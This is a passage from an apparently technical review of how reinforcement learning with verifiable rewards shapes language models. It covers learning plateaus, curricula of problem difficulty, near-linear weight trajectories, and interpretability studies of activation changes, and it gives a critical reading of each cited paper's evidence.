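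The formula also assumes that each training step follows the exact gradient. In practice, the model has to sample a correct answer first. At p = 0.001, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time.

### Gaps in difficulty

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and the mixture affects the shape of the learning curve. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which the model receives a starting state and L instructions to apply in order. The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out a single instruction, and reinforcement learning trains only its attention, which has to find the right instruction at each step. The model earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right.

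Lucky guesses aside, the model's success rate on a problem with L steps is approximately Δ^L, where Δ is roughly its reliability on a single step. The learning signal is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ). If Δ is 0.5, the model solves 3% of five-step problems but only about three in 100 trillion 45-step problems. If Δ is 0.9, it solves 59% of the five-step problems and 0.9% of the 45-step problems. Long problems therefore give almost no signal until training on short ones has made the model reliable on single steps.

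The factor 1 − Δ causes the difficulty because the signal from the short problems fades as the model masters them. If the next problems are only a few times longer, they start to provide a signal before the short problems' signal fades, and the model progresses from one length to the next with short delays. If the next problems are much longer, the short problems provide almost no signal by the time the long ones start to. Reward on the long problems then stays flat for a long time and jumps once they become learnable.

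During this plateau, attention keeps sharpening on the short problems, even though their reward has levelled off. The jump in capability thus follows a gradual internal change, much as in the arithmetic networks that Naidu and colleagues probed. As the number of possible states grows, the share of training taken up by the jump shrinks towards zero, so the transition becomes sharp in the limit. Even so, the only change inside the model is in how strongly it attends to the right instruction. Labels for every intermediate step again remove most of the barrier, and Huang and colleagues proved that supervised fine-tuning can learn problems far too long to learn from reward alone.

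They also trained two open language models to multiply numbers, rewarding only completely correct products. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With a mixture of lengths separated by small gaps, accuracy on each length began to climb soon after accuracy on the one before. With large gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, accuracy on the middle length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

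These runs support the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps, since performance on the hardest problems never rose sharply in the time allowed. Exact-match scoring also makes any rise look steeper. In real training sets, hard problems often need different skills as well as more steps, and the theory doesn't cover this.

### The base model's starting odds

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of about 3.5% and learned to produce the quotation after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. Because these are different models, the comparison alone is weak evidence that the starting rate matters. But Clay and colleagues also changed the starting rate directly by fine-tuning models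 before rewarding them. Models fine-tuned to produce the quotation then learned quickly from reward, while those fine-tuned to avoid it failed to learn.

Some of these runs may have failed only because they ended too soon. In the one-choice formula, lowering the starting probability from 3.5% to 0.5% makes the plateau about six times as long. The type of reward also matters. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour they had almost never produced before.

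Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the threshold much more precisely. They trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the base model would try the hammer at that point by choosing how often the players in the training games switched to it.

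The models had to learn this for nine pairs of obstacles and tools. Of 210 runs in which the switch was rare, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine and 19 for only some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The models therefore seem to learn a general rule of switching after failure, presumably through a shared mechanism, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the networks for one.

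The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would take off. If an attempt switches and wins with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such attempt with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all groups. A run had a 10% chance of taking off with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

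Large groups did worse with the same number of attempts because fewer groups in a run contained a success. A standard run makes 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4, about 1,280 groups get a changed lock, but with groups of 256, only about 20 do. If the hammer wins in 1% of attempts on changed locks, about 50 of the 1,280 smaller groups should contain at least one success, compared with about 18 of the 20 larger ones. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

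It also shows that whether a behavior is too rare to learn depends on the training budget. When players in the training games had switched in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. At the rate of 1 in 232, with four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

Like the seeds that Zhao, Qin and colleagues compared, these runs fall into two clusters, which resembles the coexistence of two phases. Positive feedback is a simpler explanation. Each success makes the next more likely. In runs with too few successes, rewards for using the key reduced the small chance of switching by a quarter to a half. The number of successful groups needed did not detectably change with model size, from 1.3 to 85 million weights. The split also describes only where runs end, and a run could reach either outcome gradually.

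In larger models, results seem to vary more gradually with the starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning (RL) to successive pretraining checkpoints. Checkpoints that solved more test problems within several attempts generally also solved more after RL, with no sign of a single threshold. However, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simple setting, a poor base model can get stuck permanently, because flawed reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer also earns reward and displaces the correct method.

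### Nearly straight paths

When a model already succeeds fairly often, its average performance can improve quite smoothly. Between steps 20 and 160 of RLVR on the 27-billion-parameter coding model in *iCoder-27B* (2026), the mean reward rose from 0.295 to 0.446 and the average pass rate on six benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. Performance on individual problems could still have jumped without this showing in the averages, so how the weights change during training is more informative.

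Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted straight lines to the values of individual weights and to the log-probabilities of tokens over the course of training. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. In 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, R² was typically above 0.7 for both. Under supervised fine-tuning, R² for the weights was only about 0.4, close to the average for a random walk.

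An R² of 0.7 does not rule out a jump, because a weight that stays at 0 for the first half of the run and at 1 for the second half has an R² of 0.75. Values in the main experiment centred near 0.8, only slightly higher. Extrapolation provides stronger evidence against a jump. Wang and colleagues drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 and extended it, and the resulting models continued to improve on a maths competition until about step 900. The first 300 steps had therefore already established a direction that led to further gains, which would be surprising if those gains depended on a later reorganisation.

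Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the changes are also simple in another sense. They subtracted the base model's weights from the trained model's, which gives an update matrix ΔW for each part of the network. Any such matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is the product of one column of numbers, u, and one row, vᵀ, scaled by σ. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the largest piece requires about 8,000 numbers, compared with 17 million for the full matrix. Cai and colleagues kept only this piece of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model. In models of 7 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 99% of the trained model's accuracy on average. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, or on another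 model's outputs, needed many more pieces.

The 99% is a share of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the final accuracy but 96% of the gain. Recovering 96% of the gain would still be a striking result for such a small part of the update.

A rank-1 change could happen all at once, so its timing needs separate evidence. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the position along the main direction of change advances almost linearly with training steps, with an R² above 0.98 for most weight matrices. This rules out a single clean jump in that direction but is weaker evidence of steady drift, because the leading component of a random walk in many dimensions is also nearly linear in time, with an R² of about 0.96 or more.

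Wang and colleagues think that noise straightens the path. A single reward of 0 or 1 for a long answer carries little information about any particular token, so rare details average out and only patterns common to many successful answers accumulate. They tested this by adding noise to supervised fine-tuning, which raised the median R² of the weights from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, but still more noise lowered it again.

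Their mathematical analysis suggests how training can produce both straight paths and plateaus. In it, GRPO's training steps point in a nearly fixed direction, and their size is proportional to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. This factor rises only from 0.5 to 2 as p goes from 20% to 80%, but it is about 0.03 at p = 0.1%. Models that already solve a fair share of their problems should therefore move steadily, and models that rarely succeed should move very slowly. The analysis assumes lazy training, in which the network's internal features stay close to their starting point, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

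### A web of concepts

Hu and colleagues propose that sudden gains on individual problems underlie the smoother overall curve. Their concept network (CoNet) is a toy model without a neural network. Its 800 nodes represent concepts, and each has 40 outgoing links with trainable probabilities. Reasoning is a random walk of at most 20 steps from a question node towards an answer node. GRPO trains CoNet on 128 question-answer pairs at once by strengthening the links on successful walks.

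Training leaves only a sparse set of strong links. At first, these form many separate clusters, or "skill islands". The number of islands peaks at around step 20 and then falls as they merge into one large web, with an average degree (the number of links per node) close to two. Connecting n nodes takes at least n − 1 links, and each link has two ends, so the average degree is at least 2(n − 1)/n, or 1.99 for 200 nodes. A connected web with an average degree near two is therefore almost a tree, with hardly any spare links. The percolation threshold is lower, at an average degree of one.

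CoNet's reward curve has two stages. Reward first rises quickly while successful paths get shorter, and then rises slowly while they get longer. On this account, the paths lengthen because routes across a sparse, tree-like web are long. Hu and colleagues found the same two stages in the small transformer that learned the sliding puzzle and in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights that trained on maths problems. They mapped the network directly in CoNet and in the puzzle transformer, whose states they could list in full, but not in the 1.5-billion-weight model:

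| Quantity | CoNet | 1.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fast rise, then slow | Fast rise, then slow |
| Length of successful paths or answers | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| Accuracy on individual problems | Some sharp steps | Some steep but smoother rises |
| Clusters of concepts | Many islands, then one web | Not measured |
| Average degree | Close to two | Assumed |

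The similarity between the curves is only weak evidence that the language model contains a concept web. Any training set with easy and hard problems could produce a fast rise followed by a slow one. The overall curve is also nearly the reverse of a plateau followed by a jump, because the islands start to merge just as progress slows.

The steep rises on individual problems fit the original claim better. Hu and colleagues attribute the smoothness of these rises in the language model to finite-size effects. That is possible, but they would have to compare models of several sizes to test it. CoNet also can't show that reward creates symbols, because its nodes are discrete before training begins.

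An intervention gives the theory some independent support. According to the theory, a disturbance does little harm while the islands are separate, but later it can break the few links that hold the web together. Just as the slow stage began, Hu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the language model on example solutions to problems it rarely solved, then resumed RLVR. This beat ordinary RLVR on training problems and on two outside test sets. The same fine-tuning done later caused severe forgetting. Timing clearly matters, but there may be other reasons why. For example, RLVR tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, which could make the model harder to redirect later.

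### New strategies or reweighted old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates new strategies or makes a model use its existing ones more often. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 15% chance of solving it within 16 attempts and is almost certain to do so within 1,024. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that RLVR often raises pass@k for small k but not for large k. This suggests that RLVR makes the model use existing strategies more often, since the base model could already solve the same problems with enough attempts.

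Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this in an artificial language where they could check every step. Its rules replace strings with single letters, for instance "qs" with "a", "nd" with "q" and "iq" with "s". The model has to reduce a word to one target letter and write out its steps. One solution for "ndiq" is ndiq → qiq → qs → a. Two kinds of shortcut are also valid. A macro contraction combines successive steps, such as qiq → a, and a parallel contraction combines independent steps, such as ndiq → qs.

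They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on single steps only, then rewarded it for reaching the target letter in the required format. Answers were limited to 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solution fits within this limit at difficulty 1 but increasingly exceeds it at higher levels, so shortcuts become valuable.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved only 63% of problems at difficulty 1, 19% at difficulty 2, 6% at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only the first three levels. Macro contractions started to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the shift took thousands of iterations, which is gradual even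 by the looser standard of abrupt learning.

One comparison was with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful answers and discards the failures. This worked faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, most of them invalid. GRPO can filter these out because it also learns from failures. If n of the G answers in a group succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the pressure on that step has the same sign as

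k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning would instead train the model to imitate the shortcut along with the rest of the successful answer.

Models learned shortcuts more readily if their pretraining data contained long runs of consecutive contractions. As a second control, Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up these runs while keeping the overall share of contractions the same, and the advantage largely disappeared. So the base model has to know more than the individual rules. Practice at applying them in sequence gives it sequences that reinforcement learning can compress into shortcuts.

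These results are good evidence against the view that RLVR only reweights complete solutions the base model already produces at a practical rate. But reweighting smaller parts can have the same effect as creating something new. Suppose a solution needs three shortcuts, each of which the base model takes 1% of the time. The model then has a one in a million chance of finding the whole solution, and would almost certainly miss it in 1,024 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each shortcut to 80%, the model finds the solution in 51% of attempts. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because RLVR can reweight parts the base model already produces and so reach whole solutions it almost never finds.

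The effect also occurs in larger models. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, and then trained it with GRPO. Before GRPO, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the output limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

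The two macros that training had required worked on all 42 test circuits where they applied, with new variable names each time. A related macro that the model had never needed in training worked on 7 of 9. The model never used a differently structured simplification, from "(X and Y) or X" to "X", on the 11 circuits where it would have helped. The macros therefore keep their role when the content changes, which is one of the conditions for symbolic structure, but the evidence for this comes only from the model's written steps. This flexibility may not come from the reward, because the variable names already varied in the supervised stage before GRPO.

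## What reinforcement learning changes in activations

A model's written steps can reveal a new shortcut, but they don't show how its activations have changed. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which affects activations in two ways. The model may encode the same text differently. It also writes different text, which changes its activations because its output becomes part of its input. Researchers mostly find small changes when they measure activations before the model starts to answer, which captures only the first effect. They find much larger changes when they measure during the answer, which captures both.

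### Compression on web text

Li and colleagues, who found phases of expansion and compression during pretraining, also followed one model, Tülu-3.1-8B, through its later training. It is a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one, and finally RLVR. At checkpoints from each stage, Li and colleagues measured the effective rank of the model's activations on web text, as they had during pretraining. Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and fell throughout RLVR. They show the size of these changes only in a plot and draw their conclusions from the direction.

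The compression came with less varied answers. On AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR raised the share of problems the model solved within 16 attempts but lowered the share it solved within 256. To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. It will solve 28% of the problems within 16 attempts and 99% within 256. If training makes it always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, it will solve 60% within either 16 or 256 attempts.

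Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. Their evidence is two trends in a single training run, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is loosely controlled, because RLVR used different data and started from a model whose representations the other two methods had already expanded. Since they measured the compression on web text, it may have little to do with how the model encodes maths problems.

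A lower effective rank doesn't mean that a model relies on fewer directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B, a pretrained model, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 84% to 23%, about what guessing among four options would give. Removing the top directions had little effect. The model therefore relies heavily on directions with little variance, so we can't infer from a fall in effective rank that a model has organised its knowledge into a few symbol-like variables.

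### Tic-tac-toe before and after reward

To look more closely at what a model encodes, Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions, so they could compute the best moves in each one. They used GRPO to train three open models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to choose moves. The strongest, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chose a best move in 8% of positions before training and 72% after. Formatting doesn't explain this gain, because they forced the untrained model to use the required answer format. In full games, the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160, while a trained version forfeited none of 154.

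Nagar and Tan then trained probes on a middle layer of this model, at the last token of the prompt. They scored each probe from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect separation:

| Property of the position | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reachable or impossible | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 0.86 | 0.86 |
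| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Rotation or mirror image of another position | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model played far better, but the probes recovered no more information about strategy than before. Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO changed which of these concepts dominate the activations, without adding or removing information about them. To measure dominance, they plotted layer 12's activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data, and calculated how well the plot's main axis separated the positions. Separation by whose turn it is fell 17-fold, and separation by stage of the game grew 8.5-fold.

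The evidence that stage of the game became more prominent is weaker than the evidence that whose turn it is became less so. A t-SNE plot keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. In the trained model, the score for stage of the game varied surprisingly widely between neighbouring layers, from 2,330 at layer 12 to 412 at layer 13 and 1,278 at layer 14. Nagar and Tan also ran a check without t-SNE, using the single direction with the most variance. The share of that variance explained by whose turn it is fell from 15% to 6%, which confirms that this property became less prominent, but the share explained by stage of the game stayed near 20%. The pattern was also noisier in the two smaller models.

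To find out which activations determine the move, they built 100 pairs of positions that differ in the placement of one piece and have different best moves. While the trained model processed one position, they replaced its activations at the answer token with those from the other position. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other position's best move in 66 cases, up from 10 without patching. Patching in activations from an unrelated position transferred that position's move in only 12 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Shifting the activations along the middle-layer direction for whose turn it is never made the model play for the other side.

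The model therefore probably doesn't compute its move from the direction that changed most. But patching one token can miss a lot, because information about the board may still be at the tokens that describe it in the middle layers, and later layers may then copy it to the answer token. Nagar and Tan also patched within the trained model, which shows where the decision is made but not what training changed. Copying activations from the trained model into an earlier checkpoint, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns, would come closer to explaining the gain.

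The trained model doesn't seem to have a symbolic representation of the board. Replacing X and O with random characters lowered its accuracy from 72% to 62%, and drawing the board with text characters instead of describing it in words lowered accuracy to 47%. When Nagar and Tan rotated or mirrored a position, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time.

These conclusions cover seven concepts, tested in small models and one game. The researchers varied the data and the starting point but not the seed. They saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, so they would have missed a change that appeared and reversed between checkpoints. Most importantly, they read activations from 11 of the 28 layers at the last prompt token, before the model writes its reasoning. Since accuracy rose so much while strategic information there stayed the same, some of the useful computation may happen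 later, as the model writes.

### A fixed dictionary of features

Probes can detect only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Researchers can avoid this limit with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers infer what it represents from the tokens on which it is active. If they train a new autoencoder for every checkpoint, though, feature 12 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 12 in the next.

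Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and all its checkpoints. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO for 600 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. They measured the change in each feature's average activity at the last prompt token.

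Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change at layer 27 of 28 was four to five times the largest at layer 6. The features that became more active mark arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, new reasoning steps and the edges of formulas. Those that became less active mark connecting words and the objects and units in a problem. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which compared each layer before and after fine-tuning in four models, also reports the largest changes in later layers.

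The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, a pair of tags or a box. Du and colleagues therefore scored format and correctness separately. They also added the directions of the more active features to the base model's activations to see whether these would reproduce the effect of training:

| Model | Correct, in required format | Correct, in any format | Required format, right or wrong |
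|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The rewarded score more than tripled, but the model found the right answer only slightly more often, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the early gain came from formatting. Adding the formatting features reproduced this gain fully, which is good evidence that the change in representation caused it. When Du and colleagues write that steering recovers about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, they mean steering with these features, so the figure doesn't describe an improvement in reasoning.

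They describe the changes in features as gradual. However, about 86% of the total increase in activity occurred in the first 50 steps, between the first two checkpoints, so these data can't show whether most of the change was smooth or abrupt. Using a wrapper also resembles the single choice in the earlier example, where reward produces a plateau and a jump without any reorganisation. The dictionary leaves slightly more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a reorganisation there would go unnoticed.

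### What longer training adds

Training appeared to level off because the learning rate was shrinking on a schedule. Du and colleagues restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model, and use of the required format rose from 11% to 98%. Longer training therefore made the model modestly better at finding the right answer, in addition to the much larger change in format.

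They also tested whether a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could already solve the problems that it seemed to learn through RLVR. From GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they selected 29 that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but that the trained model got right. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. This is direct evidence that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent on easy problems. It is weak evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves, such as the longer logic circuits that Abdulsalam and colleagues used.

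In the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, Du and colleagues identified features linked to arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy from 36% to 24% on GSM8K and from 21% to 12% on MATH-500, which has harder problems. Removing formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 points from reinforcement learning.

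During an answer, these features stayed active in the trained model but faded in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on a state the model has to sustain, which a constant intervention on the activations can't reproduce. This is plausible, but the features may instead stay active because the trained model keeps writing useful arithmetic, and fade in the base model because its answers stray from the problem.

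A few solved examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, from 40% to 75%, while the trained model scored 76% without examples. On MATH-500, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 36% to 45%, while the trained model scored 61%. Prompting thus produced nearly all of the gain from training on GSM8K and just over a third of it on MATH-500. The examples changed no weights, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed for the easier problems.

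### Representations that shift during the answer

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured activations before and during an answer. They compared seven related models with 7 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5-7B base model to versions specialised for reasoning. Two of the reasoning models learned by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, and one, SimpleRL, learned by reinforcement learning alone. The tasks were maths problems, a test of factual accuracy and two kinds of logic puzzle. For each task, they trained a probe to identify the right answer from the last layer's activations.

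When the probe was applied before a model had written anything, later training improved its results by less than 5 percentage points in most cases. On the hardest true-or-false version of one puzzle, the largest improvement over the base model was 2 points for the probe and 30 points for the models' own answers. On true-or-false maths questions, the largest improvements were 11 points for the probe and 49 points for the answers. So better reasoning doesn't come mainly from a better initial representation of the problem.

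As the researchers added more of the model's written reasoning, the probe's accuracy generally rose on hard puzzles and maths, and it ended highest in the strong reasoning models. On the factual test, accuracy stayed roughly level. On easy puzzles, where the probe was nearly perfect from the start, accuracy tended to fall. In a distilled model answering maths questions, the probe's confidence in the right answer before the reasoning barely correlated with its confidence afterwards (0.09). The reasoning therefore does more than spell out a conclusion the model had already reached.

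Some of the rise is probably trivial, because if a model has already written that a statement is false, a probe can read that conclusion from the text. But Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the text from that of the weights by giving one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoning written by the base model, by itself or by a distilled model. Its probe accuracy depended more on which model wrote the reasoning than on its own usual level. Rows of dots of the same length didn't help, and neither did reasoning about an unrelated problem, so extra computation doesn't explain the rise. Even the base model formed better representations when it read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning.

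This is strong evidence that the text causes most of the shift. The base model can already form useful states when given the right text, and later training mainly teaches it to write that text. The evidence is weaker for reward-based training in particular, because the distilled models outperformed SimpleRL both on the probes and in their own answers.

### Latent policy states

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose that a reasoning model moves between a small number of internal modes, and that training reorganises these modes. The modes might correspond to stages such as setting up a problem or checking a result. They compared four base models (1.5 to 32 billion weights) with versions tuned for reasoning, using three sets of maths problems and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

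They split each written answer into sentences and recorded the activations of one layer at the end of every sentence. Another network compressed these into a short list of numbers, z. They then fitted a model in which the next list depends on the current one and on a hidden state s:

z(next) = A(s) · z + b(s) + noise.

Each state has its own matrix A and offset b, and after every sentence the system stays in its state or switches to another. The arrows in the table run from the base model to the reasoning model. The third column shows how far the switching probabilities are from completely random switching, and this measure changed most consistently. The last column is calculated from the first two.

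| Base model | States in use (K) | Chance of staying (p) | Distance from random | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

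Harrasse and colleagues interpret the larger distance as a richer organisation of the switches between states. But if a system has K states and each particular switch is less likely than 1/K, the distance is exactly p − 1/K, where p is the chance of staying in the same state. This formula matches every value in the table to within about 0.02, so the distance carries almost no information about which state follows which. The number of states changed in two models, and the chance of staying in a state changed in the other two. Persistence increased a lot only in Llama, where the average stretch in one state rose from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6.

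Harrasse and colleagues still found the difference between base and reasoning models when they looked only at problems that both had solved. Shuffling the sentences destroyed the structure, so the structure depends on the order of the reasoning. But reasoning models tend to write longer answers, which could give the fitting procedure enough data to support more states.

One of their two causal tests is weaker than it sounds because it did not intervene on the network. They shuffled the state labels and found that their fitted equations predicted the activations less well, which shows only that the states are useful for describing the network. In the other test, they transplanted the reasoning models' dynamics into base models and report better performance on difficult problems. This suggests that the states capture something the models can use.

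Harrasse and colleagues argue that rewarding whole answers may encourage a model to stay in one mode, while training it to predict the next word does not. Their results don't show that reward has this effect, because three of their four reasoning models are distilled, meaning they learned by predicting the next word of another model's answers. The fourth, QwQ-32B, is the only one whose developers used reinforcement learning directly, and it differs little from its base model on the paper's measures.

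### Where and when researchers measure

Small changes in what a model writes can lead to large differences in its activations. *SRFT* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Supervised fine-tuning altered token probabilities throughout the answer, while reinforcement learning altered only a small subset and left those for numbers and mathematical statements largely unchanged. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports that the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning stay closer to those of their base models. But even if training changed only one token choice in 200, a 1,000-token answer would contain about five changed choices, any of which may change the rest of the solution. Once the answers diverge, the base and trained models process different text, so their activations would differ even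 if their weights were identical.

The findings of small and large changes are compatible because the studies measured activations under different conditions. Nagar and Tan, and Du and colleagues in their main measurements, read activations at the end of the prompt, where both versions of a model have seen the same words. Harrasse and colleagues let each model write its own answer, so the activations they measured reflect the text as well as the weights. If the base model were given the reasoning model's answers and showed the same activations, the weights would have contributed little to the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping reasoning text, and their results favour the text as the main cause.

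The results also depend on the layer. The last layers prepare the next token, so a change in how the model formats its output should be clearest there, as Du and colleagues found. The middle-layer change in the tic-tac-toe model is in which property is most prominent, and a property can become less prominent while remaining fully readable.

Some differences between layers might survive even if the text were the same. In *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with supervised ones on maths problems. They replaced each layer's output with its average. This did more damage in deeper layers of the models trained by reinforcement learning, whereas every layer mattered about equally in the supervised models. They conclude that reinforcement learning fundamentally restructures how models process problems.

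This intervention is better evidence than their other result, that probes tend to predict more accurately whether a model will answer correctly if it was trained by reinforcement learning. A probe that always predicts success is right 90% of the time for a model that solves 90% of the problems, but only 60% of the time for one that solves 60%. A probe can therefore score higher on a better model simply because that model fails less often. Comparing finished models also doesn't show which part of their training made the difference. Rahman and colleagues suspect that another difference they examined, in how much answer length varies, depends more on the whole training pipeline than on whether the model was trained with reward or supervision.

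## Signs of attractors and symbols in reasoning models

Part 4 of the claim predicts that reward pushes a model's representations towards discrete, reusable symbols, and that training keeps returning them to that form. Researchers have found symbol-like mechanisms in large language models and representations that converge as a model works, but mostly separately, and often in models that learned by predicting text.

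### Roles stored apart from words

The most detailed evidence for symbols comes from the ABA and ABB pattern game. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, two finished examples of a pattern and an unfinished third. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, it could not have relied on associations between particular words.

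To find the attention heads responsible, they used patching on pairs of prompts like "cup key cup" (ABA) and "key cup cup" (ABB). The last "cup" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. They copied the activations at that word from the second prompt into the first. Since the word is the same in both, only the role can make the model switch to the ABB answer.

They scored each head by how far the patch moved the model from the old answer to the new one:

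score = (new − old, after patching) − (new − old, before patching),

where "new" and "old" are the model's raw scores for the two answers. If the old answer leads by 10 to 6 before the patch and trails by 7 to 9 after it, the score is 2 − (−4) = 6. A different set of prompts kept the rule the same and swapped the tokens in the unfinished example, which identified heads that carry the word itself.

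Three kinds of heads stood out, and they work in sequence:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within an example and output a role, A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the finished examples to predict the role that comes next.
- In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

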